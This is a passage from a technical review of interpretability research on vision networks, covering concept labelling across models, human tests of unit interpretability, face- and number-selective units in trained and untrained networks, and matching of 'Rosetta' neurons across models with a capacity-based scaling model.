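| ViT | Labels | Most distinct concepts overall |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | Clearest labels, and a sharp rise in concepts in the last layer |
| CLIP | Images and captions | About a quarter of late labels were activities, such as golf |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden patches | Fewest concepts, with textures making up almost half of the middle labels |

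Dorszewski and colleagues conclude that the models learn similar concepts in early layers and diverge in later ones. The labelling vocabulary may explain part of this pattern. English has few words for colours, so two early layers can easily receive the same labels, while late layers can differ in hundreds of nouns.

The study also doesn't show which model has the most interpretable units. It counted a label as reliable if its score was above the layer's average, so a little over 40% of the units passed in every transformer layer. With the same cut-off for every layer and model, DINOv2 would have had the most interpretable units, unlike the self-supervised networks of 2017.

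I also doubt the choice of units, because the 768 outputs of an MLP go straight into the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The 3,072 units inside the MLP would be a better place to look for single-unit concepts.

A comparison of convolutional networks in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) suggests that depth and training both affect the share of high-level concepts in a network's last layer. That share was larger in VGG-16 than in the shallower VGG-13, and larger in a ResNet-50 with more extensive training than in the standard one. The most common label in the more extensively trained ResNet-50 was "dog", with 146 of 2,048 units, so the dog images in ImageNet still influence which features the network learns.

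### Do larger models have more interpretable units?

Concept counts can't establish whether one model's units are easier to interpret than another's, because a wider layer has more chances to match a concept. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) measured interpretability with human participants instead. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images activated it more, where guessing would be right half the time.

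The tests covered 767 units from nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. People were right about 80% of the time for every model when the examples were photographs. They did slightly worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, and more accurate classifiers were no easier to understand.

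The two new images in these tests were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme images, scores dropped sharply. So the 80% measures how well people predict a unit's most extreme responses, and they understand much less of its ordinary behaviour.

In most models, deep layers were about as easy to interpret as early ones, even though dissection finds more objects in deep layers. A unit for green may be just as predictable as a unit for dogs. The exceptions were the two models trained on 400 million captioned images, whose later layers were clearly easier to interpret.

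About 84 units per model is a small sample, but probably enough to estimate average interpretability. In a pilot study of 80 DINOv2 units, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that random subsets of 30 gave nearly the same average score as all 80, with a standard deviation of 0.014 around 0.556.

More recent work suggests that an average across units may hide a difference between two groups of them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) studied Rosetta neurons, the units with close matches in separately trained models. Its vision models had up to 5 billion parameters, over 50 times as many as the largest that Zimmermann and colleagues tested. Larger models had more Rosetta neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all units. As models grew, Rosetta neurons also became more selective and closer to responding to a single feature, while the other units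 remained less selective.

If this holds for the kinds of models Zimmermann and colleagues used, a random sample of units would increasingly miss the ones that improve, and the average could stay flat. But a more selective unit isn't necessarily easier for people to understand. Repeating the human tests on only Rosetta neurons, in models of different sizes, would show whether these shared units become clearer in larger models.

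## Do face- and number-selective units arise without being trained for?

ImageNet has no classes for faces or for numbers of objects, but some units in classifiers trained on it respond more to faces than to anything else, and others respond most to a particular number of dots. If such units recur across separately trained networks, they may be evidence that vision networks converge on concepts they were not trained to recognize, depending on what else can produce the units.

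Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, found number-selective units in a network trained to recognise objects. Such a network may still learn from relevant images, because many ImageNet photographs contain faces or several similar things. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, therefore removed all the faces from the training images and still found face-selective units. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, reported face-selective units in untrained networks with random weights. Kim, Jang and colleagues reported number-selective units in untrained networks, in work summarised by KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021).

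The main challenge to the number results comes from Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*.

### What counts as selective

Most of these studies count each position in a channel's activation map as a separate unit. A layer with 768 channels and 7-by-7 maps then has 37,632 units. Xu and colleagues instead averaged over positions and counted channels.

Nasr and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance, which splits a unit's response to an image into parts:

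$$y = \mu + \alpha_n + \beta_s + \gamma_{ns} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the unit's average response, $\alpha_n$ is the effect of showing $n$ dots, $\beta_s$ is the effect of the style of the dots, $\gamma_{ns}$ is the interaction between number and style, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. A unit is number-selective if the effect of number is significant at $p < 0.01$ but the effect of style and the interaction are not. Its preferred number is the number of dots that produces the highest average response.

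The face studies compare responses to faces with responses to other things.

| Study | Network | Test for selectivity | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Trained on ImageNet | Effect of number, no effect of drawing style | 9.6% of 37,632 units |
| Zhang and Wu | Same design, random weights | Same | 12.8% of 37,632 units |
| Baek and colleagues | AlexNet, random weights | Higher response to faces than to every other class, $p < 0.001$ for each | 0.58% of 43,264 units |
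| Xu and colleagues | AlexNet, trained without faces | Highest response to faces among 205 categories, significantly above the runner-up | 2 of 256 channels |
| Xu and colleagues | AlexNet, ordinary training | Same | 4 of 256 channels |

A unit can pass a significance test with a fairly weak preference. Baek and colleagues used 200 images per class, which is enough for a unit to pass the test against chairs even if it responds more to a random face than to a random chair only about 60% of the time.

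The number of units counted as selective also depends on the measure. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, applied four common measures of face selectivity to the same VGG-16. One measure, which requires the response to faces to be about twice the response to other images, classified up to 20% of a layer's units as face-selective, while the other three, which also account for response variability, classified at most 3%. Gale, Blything and colleagues, in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, compared four measures on AlexNet and found no unit that responded exclusively to one class.

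### Number units in an object classifier

Nasr and colleagues trained a network with eight convolutional layers on ImageNet, where it reached 49.9% accuracy. They recorded the responses of its last convolutional layer to 336 pictures of dots. The pictures covered 16 numbers (1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30) in three styles, with seven pictures for each number in each style. In the standard style, the dots had a radius of about 7 pixels and random spacing. The second style kept the total area of the dots and their average distance constant. The third used mixed shapes and, for more than four items, the same pentagonal outline around the whole group.

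Of the 3,601 units that passed the test, 1,110 preferred one dot and 826 preferred two. Few units preferred numbers in the twenties. Responses fell off gradually on both sides of a unit's preferred number, but faster towards smaller numbers.

Nasr and colleagues measured the width of this tuning by fitting a Gaussian to the average curve for each preferred number. The width grew with the preferred number on a linear scale (correlation 0.96) but hardly changed on a logarithmic one. This resembles the Weber–Fechner law, by which people and animals distinguish numbers according to their ratio, so that 10 and 20 are about as easy to tell apart as 5 and 10. Square-root and cube-root scales fitted the curves about as well as the logarithm, so the result is evidence for some compression of large numbers but doesn't establish the exact formula.

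A small additional network, trained on the selective units' responses, classified pairs of new pictures as having the same or different numbers of dots. It was right 81% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When it was wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its usual level. The network received only the selective units' responses, so its accuracy doesn't show that these units carry more information about number than other units do.

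### More images, fewer number units

Zhang and Wu objected that 336 pictures were too few to test 37,632 units. When they repeated the analysis with 20 pictures for each combination of number and style instead of seven, the share of units classed as number-selective fell from 9.6% to about 2%. With 80 pictures, it fell to zero. In an untrained network, the share started higher but also fell quickly. They concluded that the number units were a statistical artifact.

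Chance alone is a poor explanation, however. If a unit's responses had nothing to do with number or style, it would pass the test for number 1% of the time and each of the other two tests 99% of the time. That gives about 370 selective units, a tenth of what Nasr and colleagues found. The selective share would also stay near 1% however many pictures one used, instead of falling to zero. (These figures assume that the responses suit an analysis of variance, which may not be quite true after a ReLU.)

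The second half of the rule explains the fall more easily. A unit must show *no* significant effect of style, and with enough pictures even a tiny effect becomes significant. So the result suggests nearly every unit depends at least slightly on how the dots are drawn. That is a serious problem for the claim that these units represent abstract number, but it doesn't mean their response to number is noise.

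Training for number can produce units that pass the stricter test. Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to name the number of dots, and 68.4% of its units were selective. With 100 pictures per combination, about 60% were still selective. This network named the number correctly in 95.6% of new pictures drawn like its training pictures, but in 64.2% when dot sizes varied 50% more. Accuracy stayed high for one, two and four dots. For larger numbers, wrong answers clustered around the right one, so the network generalised approximately.

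### Area, density and edges

Number is hard to isolate because other properties of a picture change with it. More dots of the same size cover more area, and keeping the total area constant requires smaller dots as their number increases. In the constant-area pictures, a single dot has a radius of about 19.5 pixels, while each dot in a group of thirty has a radius of about 3.6 pixels.

The total length of the dots' edges then still rises with their number, from about 123 pixels for one dot to 673 for thirty. In the standard pictures it rises from 44 to about 1,320. A unit that added up edge length would respond more strongly to larger numbers in both styles without representing number. Nasr and colleagues' test should exclude a unit that measured only edge length, because the two styles have different amounts of edge for the same number. But with seven pictures per combination, the test could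 fail to exclude a unit that depended only partly on edge length. This would explain why such units disappear when more pictures are used.

Experimenters can measure how much each property contributes instead of asking whether a unit passes or fails. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues did this for whole networks in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* (2020). They gave networks and people the same number-comparison task, with pictures designed to show how much properties such as area and density influenced the answers.

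Kim and colleagues addressed the confound by using pairs of pictures in which the one with more dots had less total area or smaller dots. According to KAIST Breakthroughs, the number units of their untrained network could still be used to compare the number of dots in these pairs. A unit that responded only to area would fail this test, but one that responded to edge length might not.

Dot pictures also make the task easier because each item already stands out from a plain background. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) compared a trained and an untrained AlexNet on photographs of real scenes and found that the representation of number across groups of units depended on training. The study suggests that training helps by teaching the network to separate objects from their surroundings. Random weights may therefore be enough to estimate the number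 of dots in a picture, but not the number of objects in a real scene.

### How random weights could produce number tuning

Kim and colleagues traced the tuned units to earlier units whose responses simply rise or fall with number. A simplified example shows how two such units can produce a preference for a number in between. Let $m = \log_2 n$, so that $m$ goes up by 1 whenever the number of dots doubles. Suppose one earlier unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2-m)$, which falls with number, and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m-2)$, which rises. A later unit with a constant of 2 and a weight of −1 from each computes

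$$t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-m) - \mathrm{ReLU}(m-2)\big)$$

| Dots | Falling unit | Rising unit | Later unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The later unit prefers four dots. Its response is half as strong at two dots and at eight, so it falls more steeply towards smaller numbers, as in the measured curves. Other weights would move the peak. In a layer with tens of thousands of random combinations, many will peak somewhere in the range by chance.

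This account seems to contradict Nasr and colleagues, who concluded that rising and falling units, which they call summation units, are unnecessary. Such units made up only 0.5% of the last layer and 0.9% and 2.3% of the two before it. Silencing them barely affected the tuned units, and accuracy on the matching task fell only from 81% to 77%.

But the experiment defined summation units narrowly. A unit had to pass the test for number selectivity, prefer 1 or 30, and have a tuning curve close to a straight line. A unit whose response rose with number but also depended on dot size would fail the first requirement and so would not be silenced. In the last layer, 1,243 selective units preferred 1 or 30, but only about 190 of them counted as summation units. The experiment therefore left many rising and falling units active, and a later layer could build its tuning from them.

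Studies also differ in what they call "untrained". *Spontaneous emergence of number-selective units in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), the conference version of *Visual number sense*, used a trained AlexNet with its weights randomly shuffled. Shuffling destroys the learned filters but keeps the mix of large and small weights that training produced. Zhang and Wu's network had uniform random weights and gave a similar result on the original test, so the number units don't seem to depend on that mix.

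Related abilities also arise without being trained for. *Spontaneous emergence of magnitude comparison units in untrained deep neural networks* (Choi, Lee and Paik, 2022) described units that respond to the comparison between two quantities. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021) found units in an object classifier that respond most to a picture with no dots and gradually less as dots are added. Removing these units specifically impaired judgments of zero, so they help with the task. But any unit inhibited by dots would respond in the same way, so the response curve alone doesn't show that these units represent zero.

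### Face units in untrained networks

Baek and colleagues generated 100 AlexNets with random weights and recorded how units in the last convolutional layer responded to pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The pictures were matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. On average, 250 of the layer's 43,264 units responded more to faces than to any other class. The share of these face-selective units rose with depth, from 0.008% in the first layer to 0.49% in the third and 0.58% in the fifth.

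The significance threshold was not corrected for the number of units tested, so some units could have passed by chance. But if faces and chairs produced the same spread of responses, at most about 22 units would pass the comparison with chairs, and no more than that could pass all the comparisons. Most of the 250 units therefore have a real preference for these face pictures.

The units also responded more to faces than to other objects in four new sets of pictures, including computer-generated faces. They responded less to scrambled faces and to "texforms", which keep the texture of a face but not its layout. The units are therefore unlikely to be responding only to skin texture or to separate eyes and mouths.

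A unit can have a real preference that arose by chance from its random weights. With enough random filters, some will have positive and negative weights roughly where a face has light and dark regions. Baek and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They showed single units many bright and dark blobs at random positions and added up the ones that produced a response. For face units, the sum looked like a crude face.

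The researchers also looked for units selective for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found them for 39, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose images clustered more tightly in the layer's activations tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59). A frontal face and an open flower both have a simple layout that differs little from picture to picture, so a random filter has a fair chance of matching one.

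Baek and colleagues found that face units were, on average, less selective after ordinary ImageNet training than in untrained networks. The same was true when the training images included few faces. The units became more selective than untrained ones only when the researchers added a class of faces to ImageNet, and even then there were fewer face units than before training. The researchers suggest that training sharpens the strongly tuned units and removes the weakly tuned ones.

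Untrained networks can distinguish faces from chairs, but this ability doesn't extend to finer distinctions. *Challenging the Classical View* (2023) trained a simple readout on an untrained network's responses to faces from two angles and tested it on a third. The readout identified the right person only 6% to 14% of the time, depending on the layer, and its accuracy for facial expressions was about 16%, close to chance. Distinguishing faces from objects is also fairly easy for a readout. Baek and colleagues found that units selective for hands, horns, flowers or chairs worked about as well for this task as face units did, because low activity in all of these non-face units suggests a face.

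### Training without faces

To remove faces from ImageNet, Xu and colleagues ran a face detector over the images and then had two people check what remained. They also excluded monkeys, cartoons and artworks with faces. This left 662,619 training images in 736 classes, about half the original set.

An AlexNet trained on these images had two face channels in its last convolutional layer, compared with four in the ordinary AlexNet. Five more networks trained the same way had one or two each. The difference in selectivity was larger, with the face channels responding on average 3.63 times as strongly to faces as to the next-highest category in the ordinary network, but only 1.29 times as strongly in the deprived network.

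The deprived network's features could still be used to detect faces and tell them apart. When the researchers trained new classifiers on the frozen convolutional layers, the deprived network recognised 86.5% of faces as faces, against 93.9% for the ordinary network. It was slightly better at telling 133 people apart, with an accuracy of 69.3% against 65.9%. A ResNet-18 trained without faces showed a similar pattern. These results show that features learned from other objects can describe faces, but they don't show that the network could recognise faces before the new classifiers were trained on them.

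The face pictures came from a different collection than the object pictures, so the channels might respond to differences in framing or background. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of faces and tools from brain-imaging experiments, and the channels again preferred faces. The two networks also differ in the size of their training sets. A control network trained on the same number of images and classes, but with faces left in, would show how much of the weaker selectivity comes from the missing faces.

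The deprived and untrained networks also differ in their responses to upside-down faces. Baek and colleagues' untrained units responded less to inverted faces than to upright ones, as face neurons in monkeys do. Xu and colleagues found this effect in the ordinary AlexNet but not in the deprived one. Perhaps training on faceless images removes it. But the studies also measured responses differently, and averaging a channel over all positions can hide an effect that appears at a single position. Running both tests on the same network before and after deprived training would help distinguish these explanations.

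### Separate units for faces and objects

Untrained units can prefer faces without playing any part in a task. Dobs and colleagues (2022) instead asked whether a network trained to recognise both faces and objects develops separate parts for them. As *A tale of two lexica* describes, they first trained two networks of the same design, one on faces and one on objects. Each did worse on the other's task, so the best features for the two tasks differ.

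They also trained a single VGG-16 on both tasks at once. Nothing in its design reserved units for either task, but it developed a distinct set of channels for faces. According to Lado and Dobs, silencing these channels selectively impaired face recognition. This is stronger evidence of specialisation than a difference in responses, because it shows that the network uses these channels to recognise faces. But the network was trained to recognise faces, so the result doesn't show that face-selective channels can arise without such training.

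Selectivity was a poor guide to which channels mattered. Lado and Dobs ranked the channels of the last convolutional layer by each of their four selectivity measures and compared the rankings with the damage from silencing the channels. Even the best measure's correlation with the damage had a magnitude of only 0.29. The channels that each measure selected were nonetheless about equally good for identifying people.

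From the middle layers onward, the measures of face selectivity agreed with one another better in a trained network than in an untrained one. In those layers, a unit that is face-selective by one measure is therefore more likely to be face-selective by the others if the network is trained.

### What a recurring face unit is evidence for

Training can't explain why two networks with random weights both contain face units, because neither has been trained. The networks do share an architecture, the test pictures and the rule for calling a unit selective. These shared factors may also be enough to explain why two trained classifiers both contain face units, so finding the units in both is weak evidence that both networks learned a concept of faces. The same applies to number units that pass the original test.

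These units also provide little support for the theory that hard tasks force networks to develop the same features. Baek and colleagues found that ordinary ImageNet training lowers the average selectivity for faces, so the task can hardly explain why face units are common.

The strength and stability of the selectivity are better evidence of learning. A channel that responds several times as strongly to faces as to any other category appeared only in the network whose training images contained faces, and number units that stayed selective when tested with 100 pictures per combination appeared only after training on number. A count of selective units means little without the count from an untrained network of the same design, tested with the same pictures.

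Face units in different networks may not match, just as units with the same concept label may not. Xu and colleagues found at least one face channel in each of their six deprived AlexNets but did not report whether those channels respond most to the same faces.

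## Can individual neurons be matched across different models?

Researchers can test whether the face channels of two networks respond to the same faces by running the same images through both and correlating the channels' activations. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) did this for all units at once in *Rosetta Neurons*, without labels, using models that differ in architecture and training task. They named the matching units after the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in three scripts.

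### The matching algorithm

The method compares an image generator with a network that takes images as input, such as a classifier.

1. Generate a set of images and record the generator's activation maps as it produces them. Run the images through the other network and record its maps too. Every channel in every layer counts as a unit.
2. Resize the maps. If one unit has a 7-by-7 map and the other a 14-by-14 map, enlarge the smaller one by interpolation.
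3. Correlate every unit in one model with every unit in the other, over all images and all positions. With 1,600 images and 14-by-14 maps, each correlation compares 313,600 pairs of values. A high score requires the two units to be active in the same places in the same images.
4. Keep only mutual nearest neighbours. If $N_K(j)$ is the set of the $K$ units in the other model that correlate most with unit $j$, the matches are

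$$M_K = \{(j,k) : k \in N_K(j) \ \text{and}\ j \in N_K(k)\}$$

5. Merge across models. Repeat the first four steps with the same generator and other networks, and keep the generator units that have a partner in every network.
6. Cluster duplicates. Match the generator with itself, and combine groups whose generator units are mutual neighbours. Each cluster counts as one concept.

Nothing in these steps requires matched units to be in corresponding layers.

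### A correlation table by hand

Suppose models A and B have three units each, and we record them at two positions in two images.

| Image and position | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2, right | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both $a_1$ and $b_1$ have a mean of 1. Subtracting it leaves (3, −1, −1, −1) and (2, 0, −1, −1). The products add up to 6 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 8, and the squares add up to 12 and 6, so the correlation is $8/\sqrt{12 \times 6} = 0.94$. The other pairs work the same way:

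| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.94 | −0.47 | −0.73 |
| $a_2$ | 0.82 | 0.41 | −0.95 |
| $a_3$ | −0.47 | −0.47 | 0.37 |

With $K = 1$, a pair is a match if its correlation is the highest in both its row and its column. That gives two matches, $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$. $a_2$ correlates most strongly with $b_1$, but $b_1$ correlates more strongly with $a_1$, so $a_2$ stays unmatched.

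The rule kept a pair with a correlation of 0.37, in which each unit explains 13% of the other's variance, and dropped a pair with a correlation of 0.82. It checks whether two units are each other's best match, regardless of how similar they are. With $K = 2$, $a_2$ would match both $b_1$ and $b_2$.

Merging can weaken the matches further, because it compares the networks only through the generator. If a generator unit correlates at $r_1$ with a unit in one network and at $r_2$ with a unit in another, the correlation between those two units can be as low as

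$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

When both correlations are 0.9, the two units must correlate at 0.62 or more. When both are 0.7, they need not correlate at all.

### The first results

Dravid and colleagues applied the method to eight kinds of model. Five take images as input: three ResNet-50s (one trained on labels, one on captions and one without supervision) and two self-supervised vision transformers. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators trained to make a second network classify their output as real rather than generated. With 1,600 generated images and $K = 5$, the method typically found about 50 concepts per dataset.

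For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt. They also included contours, shading and skin tone, which a fixed list of labels could miss.

The study doesn't report how many units stayed unmatched. A ResNet-50 has more than 20,000 channels, so unless the clusters were very large, most of its units were not matched across all the other models. The published dictionaries also cover narrow sets of images, such as a single ImageNet class or only cats. Two units that agree on pictures of tench could behave differently on cars.

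Dravid and colleagues warn that some matches may rest on spurious correlations. In one example, a StyleGAN-XL unit and a ResNet-50 unit both seemed to represent a dog's tongue. In a picture of a dog with no visible tongue, both were still active where the tongue would normally be. The units do match, but they may represent the surroundings of a tongue, so it is less certain that "tongue" is the right label for them.

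### Matches in larger models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, from June 2026, examines how the number of matches changes with model size. It covers vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters and about 40,000 to 600,000 MLP units. The researchers paired generators with transformers of similar size from three families: OpenCLIP, trained on captioned images; DINOv2, trained without labels; and Pixio, trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, but these generators were diffusion models of a kind that produces an image in one step. The researchers used 50,000 generated images, spread evenly over the ImageNet classes, and the stricter rule of $K = 1$.

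The number of matches $R$ grew as a power of the number of units $N$:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families. Larger models have more matched units, but because $\alpha$ is below 1, these make up a smaller share of the total.

| Exponent | Matches after a tenfold increase in units | Share of units matched, relative to before |
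|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

The trend held under a stricter definition, which counted only units that matched in two comparisons with different families. It also held for larger values of $K$, which added matches but hardly changed the exponent. Language models with up to 30 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range.

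The power law fitted the counts closely, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99. This is limited evidence for a power law, because each vision curve has only three to five points, and almost any steady increase looks fairly straight on logarithmic axes with so few points. The generator family also changed with size along a curve. The smaller pairs all used one family, and the two largest sizes used two others.

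DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is a clear exception, as its matches did not increase steadily with model size. An extra training constraint keeps its intermediate activations close to certain statistics from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how features are distributed across units. If so, the scaling law depends on the training method and is not a general property of large vision models.

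### Could the method produce the matches by itself?

A larger model has more candidate units, so the number of matches might grow even if the models shared nothing. Suppose two models have $N$ units each and all the correlations between their units are independent random numbers. A given pair is a match if its correlation is the highest of the $2N - 1$ values in its row and column, which happens with probability $1/(2N-1)$. With $N^2$ pairs, we expect about $N/2$ matches. Two unrelated models with 40,000 units each would then have about 20,000 matches.

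The researchers ran two tests. They first matched untrained networks with random weights, and found few matches and no consistent growth with size. They then matched trained networks after shuffling the positions in one model's activations, so that each unit kept its range of values but the values being compared came from different images and places. This left only about 20 to 100 matches, again without a trend.

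These counts are far below $N/2$, probably because correlations within a model are not independent. If many units respond alike, they tend to share a nearest neighbour in the other model, which can have only one mutual partner. Whatever the reason, the baselines show that the matching procedure doesn't produce the growth by itself.

But they don't show that the matches are close. Even counting each of the 50,000 images as a single observation, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.004. A pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.05 would be well above chance and still have almost nothing in common.

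The choice of images affects the matches somewhat. When the researchers matched an OpenCLIP model with a DINOv2 model, generated images gave 93% as many matches as real photographs. Of all the matches found with at least one of the two image sets, about 80% were found with both. Together these figures imply that about 86 of every 100 matches found on photographs also appear on generated images.

### Do matched units respond to one thing?

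Shared units would be more useful for understanding networks if each one had a single meaning. To test whether they do, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a unit, along with the unit's activation maps, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. They tested five sets of 100 matched units and five sets of 100 unmatched units in each model.

As OpenCLIP models grew, GPT-5.4 judged a larger share of matched units, and a smaller share of unmatched units, to have a single meaning. The same happened in DINOv2 and in the diffusion models. The researchers call this the neuron polarisation effect.

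They also tested the judge, GPT-5.4. After it was shown a unit's top 20 images, it had to pick out which of ten new images activate the unit. Five were the unit's next strongest images, and five were chosen at random from the weaker half. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it missed about 30% of the activating images.

This check is only partly relevant because it tests whether GPT-5.4 can tell what activates a unit, while the study relies on its judgment of whether that is one feature or several. A judge that noticed that the InceptionV1 unit responds to both cats and cars would predict well which new images activate it, whether it counted them as one feature or two. The count also depends on how broadly one defines a feature. A unit for cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a feature and two if it doesn't. A consistent bias toward broad or narrow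 definitions would affect the absolute percentages more than the opposite trends in the two groups.

Zhou and Klindt (2026) provide independent evidence in *Complete or Sparse*. They compared VGG-19, ResNet-50, a ViT-Base and a small DINOv2 model on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored units with an automated version of the interpretability test that Zimmermann and colleagues had given to people, then found each unit's strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any unit in another model. In all twelve directed pairs of models, more interpretable units tended to have a closer match.

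This comparison doesn't use GPT-5.4 or the mutual-neighbour rule, so it avoids two possible sources of error in the June study. However, it covers only one late layer in each network. For the two transformers, it uses the outputs for the class token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image. These outputs have no privileged basis. Zhou and Klindt also tested neurons from two macaques and found a positive relationship in both directions, but it was not statistically significant.

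### A limited budget for clean units

The June study proposes a model based on superposition to explain both the slow growth and the polarisation. In this model, most features have to share units, but a few can each have a nearly clean unit of their own. These should be the features that reduce the network's loss most.

The model ranks features by importance and assumes that importance falls as a power of rank $r$:

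$$w_r = C\,r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

For each feature, $s_r$ measures how well its best unit isolates it. This is the variance that the feature contributes to the unit, divided by the variance from everything else, including noise. The network then chooses the values of $s_r$ that solve

$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm comes from treating a unit as a noisy measurement of its feature. Raising $s_r$ from 0 to 1 halves the uncertainty about the feature, measured as variance, while raising it from 10 to 11 barely helps. The limit is proportional to $N$ because the model assumes that the total variance of the activations grows at most in proportion to the number of units, and that every unit has some minimum noise.

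At the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that receives any. Otherwise the network could gain by moving some from one feature to another. So for some constant $\mu$,

$$\frac{C\,r^{-\beta}}{1+s_r} = \mu$$

Let $r_0$ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. Then $\mu = C\,r_0^{-\beta}$, and solving for $s_r$ gives

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0$$

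with $s_r = 0$ for all less important features. The isolation of all features together must use up the budget. Treating rank as continuous and integrating $s_r$ from rank 1 to rank $r_0$ gives an equation for the cutoff:

$$\kappa N = \frac{r_0^{\beta} - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1$$

For large $r_0$, the term $r_0^{\beta}$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Suppose a feature produces a match when its isolation reaches some threshold $\tau$. Features at all ranks up to $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, a fixed fraction of $r_0$, reach this threshold. The number of matches therefore also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so $\alpha = 1/\beta$.

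With $\beta = 2$, the budget equation simplifies to $\kappa N = (r_0 - 1)^2$. The table uses this case with a threshold of 3.

| Budget $\kappa N$ | Cutoff $r_0$ | Features above the threshold | Isolation of feature 1 | Isolation of feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 10 | 5 | 99 | 3 |
| 324 | 19 | 9 | 360 | 13 |
| 8,100 | 91 | 45 | 8,280 | 330 |

Increasing the number of units a hundredfold increases the number of matches ninefold. The features polarise as predicted. Those already above the threshold become much cleaner, while the number without any isolation grows at least as fast as the network, and these features share the remaining units.

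The researchers simulated pairs of networks with up to 131,072 units and recovered the predicted exponents with their usual matching procedure. Because they built the simulated activations from the model's own allocation, this confirms that the procedure can detect such a pattern, but not that real networks have it.

The model also doesn't predict the observed exponent, because nobody has measured $\beta$ for a vision network and values between about 1.4 and 2 reproduce the whole observed range. A stronger test would estimate how much each feature reduces the loss and fit $\beta$ to those estimates before comparing $1/\beta$ with the growth in matches. Polarisation is a better test, because the direction the model predicts for it doesn't depend on $\beta$.

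Units that each represent a single feature can arise even when a network has no shortage of units. In a theorem by Zhou and Klindt, a classifier has exactly as many units as there are underlying variables in the data. If its activations are nonnegative and as small as possible, each unit represents one variable, provided the data meet certain conditions. In a small experiment with five variables, three of ten networks came close to this result without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With enough weight decay, all ten did. If two networks trained on the same data both reached this result, their units would match.

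### How close are the matches?

The capacity model makes a prediction about correlations that the June study doesn't test. If a feature has isolation $s$ in both models and the interference in one is unrelated to that in the other, its two units correlate at

$$r = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

The model requires a threshold above 1, so that no two features can be assigned to the same unit. Every true match should therefore have a correlation above 0.5. The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, and neither Rosetta study reports how strongly its matched units correlate. If many matches fall below 0.5, like the pair $a_3$ and $b_3$ in the example, the counts include units that are not shared under the model.

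Older results suggest that match quality could vary widely between units. Li and colleagues compared AlexNet-like networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In the first layer, the correlation between a unit and its best partner ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth of the five convolutional layers. Using mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, made little difference, and seven of the eight closest pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

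The strictest count comes from language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. For each unit $i$ they calculated an excess correlation,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j r_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \tilde r_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

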